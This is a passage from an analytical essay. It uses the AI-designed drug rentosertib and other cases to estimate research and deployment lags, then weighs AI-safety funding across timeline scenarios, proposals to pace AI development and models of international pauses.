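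Insilico skipped the larger mid-stage trial in China and went straight to phase III, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Even so, 25 months passed between the last patient's final visit in phase IIa and the first dose in phase III. The new trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks each. Its lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III if conditions are favourable.

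That estimate is plausible. In phase IIa, 22 centres recruited 71 patients in nine months. At the same rate per centre, 47 centres would need 19 months to recruit 320. Treating the last patient for a year would bring the total to 31 months, before data analysis and regulatory review.

If all goes well, rentosertib will therefore reach Chinese patients in 2029 or 2030, ten or 11 years after the search for a target began, near the lower end of the usual ten to 15. AI clearly sped up only the search for a drug candidate, which took a year and a half. At the usual speed, that stage would have taken one to three and a half years longer, so AI has shortened the whole path by between a tenth and a quarter. Even if the candidate had been found instantly, the other stages would still have taken about nine years, just as the steps that aren't automated limit how fast a partly automated research project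 can go.

Approval would not guarantee wide use either. The phase III trial covers only China, and an outside expert told Drug Discovery News that the existing drugs will be hard to displace because they are about to lose patent protection and become cheaper.

### How many AI-designed drugs are in trials

In March 2026 researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates in clinical testing at 69 companies, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*. There had been about 117 eight months earlier. Most of the candidates are still in early trials. Counts vary with the definition, and Fortune (2025), for example, cited a Boston Consulting Group figure of 75.

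No regulator in the United States or the European Union had approved an AI-discovered drug by 25 November 2026, according to the anonymous website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from the Japanese company Takeda, which expects an FDA decision in the first quarter of 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is disputed. pharmaphorum's *Insilico ends 2025 with $293m Hong Kong IPO* calls it AI-designed, but its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation and worked on a known target. The website dates that work to around 2016, which would make the drug's path to a decision about as long as rentosertib's.

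AI could also help by choosing drugs that fail less often. ProMarket describes an analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, in which 80 to 90 per cent passed phase I, far more than usual. In phase II, which first tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, which is the usual rate. More recently, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reported that 45 per cent of drugs at companies built around AI advance from phase II, compared with 29 per cent across the industry, but noted that the data are limited.

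If that advantage is real, it would shorten the wait for a treatment even though each trial takes as long as before. Suppose a company tries one candidate after another in two-year phase II trials. With a 29 per cent success rate, it would take an average of 6.9 years to find one that works, compared with 4.4 years at 45 per cent.

### Can AI compress a century of biology?

Dario Amodei predicted in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He was writing about AI far more capable than the software used to pick TNIK, so rentosertib's history can't refute his prediction, but it gives an idea of what would have to change for the prediction to come true.

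Progress could be ten times faster overall without every drug moving ten times faster. If AI found a century's worth of good candidates in one year, companies could test many of them at the same time, given enough money, hospitals and patients. But at rentosertib's pace, each would take another nine years. That would use up all of Amodei's longer period and leave no time for discoveries that build on the trial results. His prediction therefore depends on much shorter trials as well as better candidates.

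Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because many drugs work only slightly. This is partly right. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. If rentosertib were twice as effective, its phase III trial could enrol 80 people in about five months, and the last of them would finish after 17 months instead of 31.

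But a small trial misses rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one person in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 80 people has an 8 per cent chance of including such a case. With 3,000 people the chance is 95 per cent ($1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$). Takeda's phase III results for zasocitinib come from nearly 3,000 patients.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly in safety-critical fields, where mistakes can kill people. Rentosertib's years of trials don't support this prediction, because it is about how soon people let AI do safety-critical work, and any new drug has to go through trials, however it was designed.

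Drug companies have adopted AI quickly in the laboratory, where a mistake wastes money but doesn't hurt a patient. Novo Nordisk told CNA that it now needs three rounds of designing and testing a molecule instead of about eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight. That would cut the work from about 64 weeks to 12. This is also a company's own claim, but several rivals report similar gains.

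AI has made less progress in human testing. Sanofi says an AI-based analysis let it skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug, which saved at least a year. Other companies use AI to simulate whole trials, mainly to decide which real ones are worth running. One of them, BioinvestGPT, correctly predicted the outcomes of five out of six prominent trials, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11 per cent of the time. The simulation's one error was to forecast success for a heart drug that then failed, which is the dangerous kind of mistake. Regulators have good reason not to accept such simulations in place of patients yet, and so far Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation fits this part of the field well.

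The AI Futures Project replied that much more capable AI would invalidate estimates based on the slow spread of earlier technologies. For drugs, whether this is true depends on how much of the delay is avoidable. Patients in rentosertib's phase IIa trial took the drug for 12 weeks, and those in phase III will take it for 52. These treatment periods add up to about 15 months of the nine years after Insilico named its candidate. The rest includes animal tests and early safety trials, but also a lot of recruiting, paperwork and waiting for decisions.

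Better AI could shorten some of that, so the nine years are not a fixed limit. COVID-19 vaccine makers avoided much of the usual waiting without advanced AI. Capable AI might plan such a programme well, but hospitals would still have to recruit the patients and regulators would have to accept the evidence. Waqas Haque, a doctor who helped compile the count of 129 drugs, expects many more AI drugs to enter trials in the next three years but doesn't expect regulators to approve them any sooner.

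Amodei said in November 2026 that he still expects AI to speed up trials substantially, and US regulators announced measures that autumn to make them faster. Rentosertib's history doesn't show that a tenfold compression is impossible, but AI has so far removed very little of the time that would need to be cut to achieve it.

### Vaccines, air filters and software

Pandemic defenses face these limits to different degrees. Vaccines face most of them, because they need human trials and factories. Moderna designed its vaccine molecule in days in 2020, so a better design tool would have saved almost no time at that step. Such a tool would help more with a virus like HIV, for which nobody has found a vaccine design that works. For other viruses, funders could save more time by paying to test a general vaccine method on related viruses before an outbreak and to keep factories ready.

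Air filtration doesn't need years of drug trials, and effective filters already exist, so the delay comes from making and installing them. If a country wants to fit filters in 100,000 school buildings and its crews can complete 400 a week, the job will take 250 weeks, or nearly five years, even if AI designs a perfect filter tomorrow. Twice as many crews would halve the time, and portable units that plug into a socket could cut it further.

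These delays don't apply to software that screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the genes of a dangerous virus. But DNA suppliers still have to choose to use it. Software that controls hospital equipment or a power grid may also need long testing.

Faster design can also help attackers more than defenders. An AI system that speeds up vaccine design may help someone design a dangerous virus, and that person doesn't need a phase III trial or a regulator's approval. Even if AI makes both kinds of design ten times faster, the vaccine still has to go through testing and manufacturing. A funder who expects AI to speed up design should therefore put a larger share of current spending into the slow steps, such as trials of vaccine methods, standby factories and filters in buildings.

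## The cases compared with the forecasts

In the seven cases, the lags range from days to decades, and a case that was quick at one stage was often slow at the next. The first premise of the argument from short timelines, that steering takes years to decades, describes steering as a single slow process and doesn't account for this variation.

| Case | Response lag | Research lag | Deployment lag |
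|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices and patents | Half of the response within about 4 years, including some research | Under 2 years before filing, on average | Not measured by patent counts |
| Public energy research | Not timed separately | 3 to over 10 years from grant to papers; 18 to 41 from invention to market for power plants | 5 to 21 years for power plants |
| Drugs and vaccines | About 1 year to extra vaccine trials | 7 to 8 years from first trial to approval; 17 to 24 from public research to FDA application | Not measured |
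| COVID-19 vaccines | Days to weeks | 11 months, after 15 years of work on RNA | About 7 months from first use to a billion doses (Oxford) |
| AI safety work | Weeks after an incident; 7 months for one grant programme | About 4.5 years for learning from human feedback | About 1 year |
| AI systems that do safety research | Not measured, possibly hours | Up to 48 hours for each known fault; two open questions failed | Not yet shown |
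| AI-designed drug (rentosertib) | Not measured | 18 months to a candidate, then about 9 years to approval if all goes well | Not yet approved |

The periods measured in these figures start and end at different events, so small differences between rows mean little, but the large ones are real.

### What made some cases fast

The quickest responses used existing ideas. Vaccine makers took shelved candidates into trials, Moderna applied a finished method to a new virus, and Anthropic's agents mostly refined published techniques. Nobody had a workable idea for an HIV vaccine, and treating the problem as urgent did not produce one.

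Existing specialists matter for a similar reason. Established clean-energy inventors responded to gas prices sooner than newcomers did. Anthropic could quickly move engineers to security work because they already had most of the skills, but alignment research has fewer such people to draw on.

Physical testing takes a minimum amount of time, which more money can only partly reduce. Testing, together with the recruiting and paperwork it requires, takes up most of the time the drug rentosertib needs to reach approval. Most AI safety research does not need physical testing.

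How quickly a result spreads depends on who has to adopt it. OpenAI could switch its paying developers to InstructGPT by itself, whereas millions of households had to decide whether to buy a car. Frontier AI is closer to the InstructGPT case, because a handful of companies make the most capable systems. But a safety method protects people only from the systems that use it. If every organisation able to train a dangerous model has to adopt the method, the lag depends on the most reluctant one, and none of the seven cases measures a lag of that kind.

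A project needs all of these conditions at once. Training a known fault out of a model meets nearly all of them. Showing that a new, more capable system is safe lacks the first condition, a ready idea, and may also lack the specialists.

### How much could be in place by the deadline

Suppose a government or a large funder gives a strong and lasting signal in January 2027, and research effort responds as energy patents did. Suppose also that each piece of effort needs *D* further years before anyone can use the result. (*D* is a delay here, not the deadline as in earlier formulas.) If the deadline is *T* years away, only the effort under way by year *T* − *D* can have produced results in time. The share of the full response in place at the deadline is then

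$$1 - 0.829^{\,T-D},$$

or zero if *D* is as long as *T* or longer.

If the deadline is the end of 2029 and the research takes two years, *T* is 3, *D* is 2 and the share is 17 per cent. If the deadline is the end of 2035 and the research takes five years, the share is 53 per cent. The second share is about three times as large, despite the slower research, because people have had four years to respond instead of one.

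Popp's figure of 0.829 is only an illustration here, because nobody has measured the equivalent for AI. The response could well be faster in AI, since a company can order its staff to switch projects. If half of the remaining response arrived each year, the two shares would be 50 and 94 per cent. But even an immediate response would be too late for research that takes longer than the time left, such as a five-year project with three years to go.

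The formula gives the rate at which results arrive at the deadline, but the total by then is proportionally lower. In the 2035 example, results would have arrived for four years, at 17, 31, 43 and 53 per cent of the full rate in successive years. The total would be 36 per cent of what an immediate full response would have produced.

The projects in a real programme also have different delays. If half need one year and half need five, the average delay is three years, and with three years left the formula gives a response of zero. But the one-year projects would reach 31 per cent of their full response in that time, and the programme as a whole would reach 16 per cent. A funder who knows only the average delay could wrongly cancel the programme.

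### A range of deadlines

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The table below uses these dates and 2029 as deadlines, and gives each a probability made up for illustration. The 40 per cent for 2027 is in line with thezvi's estimate for a superhuman AI researcher, and the later dates allow for the possibility that Naam is right.

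| Deadline (end of year) | Assumed probability | Share if D = 0 | Share if D = 2 | Share if D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 2029 | 30% | 43% | 17% | 0% |
| 2035 | 20% | 82% | 73% | 53% |
| 2045 | 10% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Expected share | – | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| Part of it from 2035 and 2045 | – | 57% | 83% | 100% |

The median of this distribution is 2029. A funder who planned only for that year would expect 17 per cent from two-year research and nothing from five-year research. Across the whole distribution, the expected shares are 29 and 20 per cent. Most of the difference comes from dates that the table gives only a 30 per cent probability.

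Someone more convinced of short timelines might put 60 per cent on 2027, 30 on 2029, 7 on 2035 and 3 on 2045. The expected share then falls to 13 per cent for two-year research and 6 per cent for five-year research. The two late dates have a combined probability of 10 per cent but still account for 61 per cent of the expected effect of the two-year research.

### The three premises

The first premise holds for a new kind of technology that starts from basic research, but not for putting a known technique into use. The argument looks stronger than it is because it compares the lags in the slowest cases with the earliest deadlines.

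The second premise, that transformative AI may arrive in the late 2020s, is reasonable, but the forecasts have moved a great deal in both directions. According to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the Automated Coder at May 2031 and superintelligence at July 2034, about four years later than its previous model. By August 2026 the group members' median forecasts for the Automated Coder were 16 to 42 months earlier than May 2031, and in November they moved their forecasts earlier again. A funder who cancelled slow projects whenever the forecasts moved earlier and started new ones whenever they moved later would probably finish none of them.

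The third premise is that effects after transformative AI don't count. Whether that holds depends on how much of the danger comes after the milestone used in a forecast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. In its main example, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%, so results that arrive a year after the Automated Coder would still be very valuable. These numbers are assumptions, several taken from the AI Futures Project, and the period could be much shorter. Still, a funder who treats the first milestone as the deadline may dismiss useful work.

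The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. If the deadline is early, steering that depends on new science or newly trained people will come too late.

### What can still work late

If time is short, the most promising interventions act near the end of the process. A company can apply a safety method that already works, monitor its models more closely, give outside evaluators access or hold back a release. Forethought likewise thinks detailed plans for reducing risk with ready-to-use techniques are most valuable on short timelines.

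Such measures may not be enough. thezvi writes that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. Mother Jones reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. With six months left, the formula gives 9 per cent even for effort that produces usable results immediately. Late measures can reduce a known risk, but only if earlier work has produced something to apply.

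Slow investments supply that earlier work if the deadline turns out to be late. Forethought's examples include outreach to students, support for candidates for junior political office who may later hold more influential posts, and building up AI safety research in China. If such an investment takes eight years to produce results, its expected share under the first set of probabilities is 12 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the 2045 deadline. This return is modest but could be worthwhile if the investment takes few resources. Waiting to see whether timelines are long would lose part of it, because the results arrive eight years after the work starts.

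thezvi rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and also plans that fail if the crucial events come later. One organisation can hardly meet both standards with every project, but a funder can meet them with a mix.

### Why researchers and funders should plan for different dates

The expected shares give an effect in 2045 the same weight as one in 2027. Forethought examines how their value differs, using the term "leverage" for the expected impact of an effort if a given timeline turns out to be true. Leverage does not include the probability of that timeline.

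The leverage of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Two people separately estimated the second factor. Each multiplied guesses about how likely it was that the world would avoid extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, that people with good enough values would have influence, and that they would use it well. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068.

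The two sets of figures are far apart, but their ratios are similar, at 1.29 and 1.54. An effort aimed at 2027 therefore has to remove about 30 to 50 per cent more risk than one aimed at 2035 to be worth as much. Both estimates fall again for 2045, mainly because the estimators expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

Forethought thinks that researchers and policy specialists who already know the field can plausibly remove that much more risk on short timelines, because the danger is greater if AI arrives early and fewer other people will have had time to work on it. Funders, however, would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well if AI research is automated by the end of 2027, because good people would be scarcer than money and there wouldn't be time to set up organisations and train staff.

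Funding can also grow in the meantime. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Eight more years at those rates would make its resources two to six times as large. Governments and other donors would probably also be spending more by then, which would leave fewer neglected opportunities.

Forethought concludes that work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years. It suggests that researchers focus on the early end of that range and funders on dates nearer 2035. For other work to improve the future, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, it tentatively favours focusing on timelines longer than ten years.

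The response lag explains much of the difference between researchers and funders. A researcher who can start right away has almost no lag, while a funder has to find researchers first. But 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 in the table above, so an effort would have to remove about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much risk in the 2035 scenario to be worth as much there. Funding that takes two years to have any effect easily meets that threshold, because it would remove no risk by the end of 2027.

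Forethought's estimators call several of their numbers guesses, and say they could have put short timelines first if they had made the estimates on another day. The distinction between people who can act now and money that can't be spent yet is more convincing than the exact dates, because it doesn't depend on those guesses.

### Moving the deadline

Slowing AI development would leave more time for every kind of safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't propose to halt training.

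In the formula, adding two years before the deadline has the same effect as shortening the research by two years. With *D* = 0, moving the deadline from three years away to five raises the share in place from 43 to 61 per cent. The share rises more for two-year research, from 17 to 43 per cent, but does not rise for five-year research, because its first results would arrive only at the new deadline. If every date in the table were two years later, the expected share would rise from 29 to 46 per cent for two-year research, but only from 20 to 23 per cent for five-year research.

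The measures now proposed would gain much less than two years. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines principles for a law, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of its successors. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what the waiting period would achieve if it applied to every improvement from January 2027.

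| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions. In Lifland's model, delaying one large training run by six weeks would set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the company's other research carries on. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this setback. If the deadline is three years away, gaining two months would raise the share for two-year research from 17 to about 20 per cent. Larsen and Dean's cap on research computing, which they think would gain about a year, is closer to what Amodei has in mind.

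Slowing AI development also takes time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei concedes that passing laws can take time and wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime. But he also says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. A law that takes 18 months to pass and enforce would come too late to delay something that happens at the end of 2027.

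### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection is that a rival would catch up. Gan's model shows why a halted leader may have longer than its lead suggests. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying slows down as the gap closes. If *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops, and both had been advancing at the same speed, then

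$$\frac{\text{time to catch up}}{\text{original lead}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

If copying contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, the ratio is 2, and a six-month lead lasts for 12 months. Gan took both the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to the amount of copying, so the example doesn't measure any real country's lead.

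Even so, 12 months is less than the longer of Amodei's two figures. Slowing down at home could also make the world less safe. In Gan's simulations with a racing rival, two domestic rules lowered the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raised the global risk. One of them, a delay before companies could use new models for research, is similar to Amodei's waiting period. Such rules slow the leader late in the process, when AI is most dangerous and the rival can catch up.

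A pause by both countries avoids this problem, but each has to be able to catch the other cheating. Gan points out that this gets harder with time, because computing power keeps growing during a pause. A country that secretly restarts can then catch up faster, and the other has less time to respond. In his example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Both countries would find the agreement worth keeping until month 18.9, or until month 25.5 if each could verify that the other was doing matching safety research. The agreement would last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would have no reason to sign if it cost twice as much.

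In the model, the benefit of a joint pause depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. If it can, a two-year joint pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe to 7 per cent, from 80 per cent if both countries race. If it can't, the chance after the same pause is 79 per cent.

Lifland thinks one or two years would not be enough anyway. In his view, making the risk very small takes many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would have to wait for its benefits.

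Neither government welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Since then the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, though a hotline falls far short of an agreement to pause.

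Delay may also increase other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, distinguishes the one-off risk of creating superintelligence from risks that build up every year, such as nuclear war. More time lowers the first but exposes the world for longer to the others, which a safe superintelligence might remove. He guesses that a year of alignment research cuts the risk from AI by about one percentage point. On that basis, delay is worthwhile as long as the other risks together add less than one point a year. Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 points. Engineered pandemics and war are harder to judge, and AI itself may be making them more likely.

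The main disagreement is therefore over how much a year reduces the risk, and the estimates differ widely. McAleese started from a risk of 50 per cent and assumed that alignment would take about 50 years to solve. In Gan's model, a year of research removes nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk, a figure he got by fitting the model to a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Neither figure is a measurement. Researchers have made quick progress on known faults since McAleese wrote, which suggests that he was too pessimistic about those, but this progress is weak evidence about the faults of systems that don't exist yet.

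The value of a year also depends on when it comes. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that it focused on hypothetical threats and ignored the misuse of AI at the time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei did not support a pause then, because he thought the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The history of learning from human feedback partly supports him, because that method had to wait for better models. But people who began training as safety researchers in 2023 would be useful now, even if they had no good model to study at first.

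### Choosing a path before anyone knows which is safe

Steering towards safer technology also requires knowing which technology is safer, years ahead if the steering is slow. Somebody who wants to speed up one kind of machine learning at the expense of another has to predict which kind will lead to powerful AI and how it will behave. Such judgements can look badly wrong later, as did Bostrom's decision to list superintelligence among the protective technologies.

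This objection applies most strongly to the slowest and most specific investments. McAleese expects alignment research to become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers will be more certain which techniques its developers will use. Some work is useful on almost any path, such as improving computer security, independent evaluation and training researchers who can change subject. A funder with a long horizon can favour this work and choose between designs later.

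Waiting uses up time, though, so whether it helps depends on the deadline. Suppose there are three possible designs for advanced AI, and each needs its own five years of safety research. A funder who picks one now has a one-in-three chance of being right. If the deadline is nine years away, picking now gives an expected share of 18 per cent (a third of 53), while waiting two years until the right design is clear gives 31 per cent. If the deadline is seven years away, picking now gives 10 per cent and waiting gives nothing. A funder with enough money could start research on all three designs and drop two later, much as the wartime atomic bomb programme did with its ways of making bomb material.
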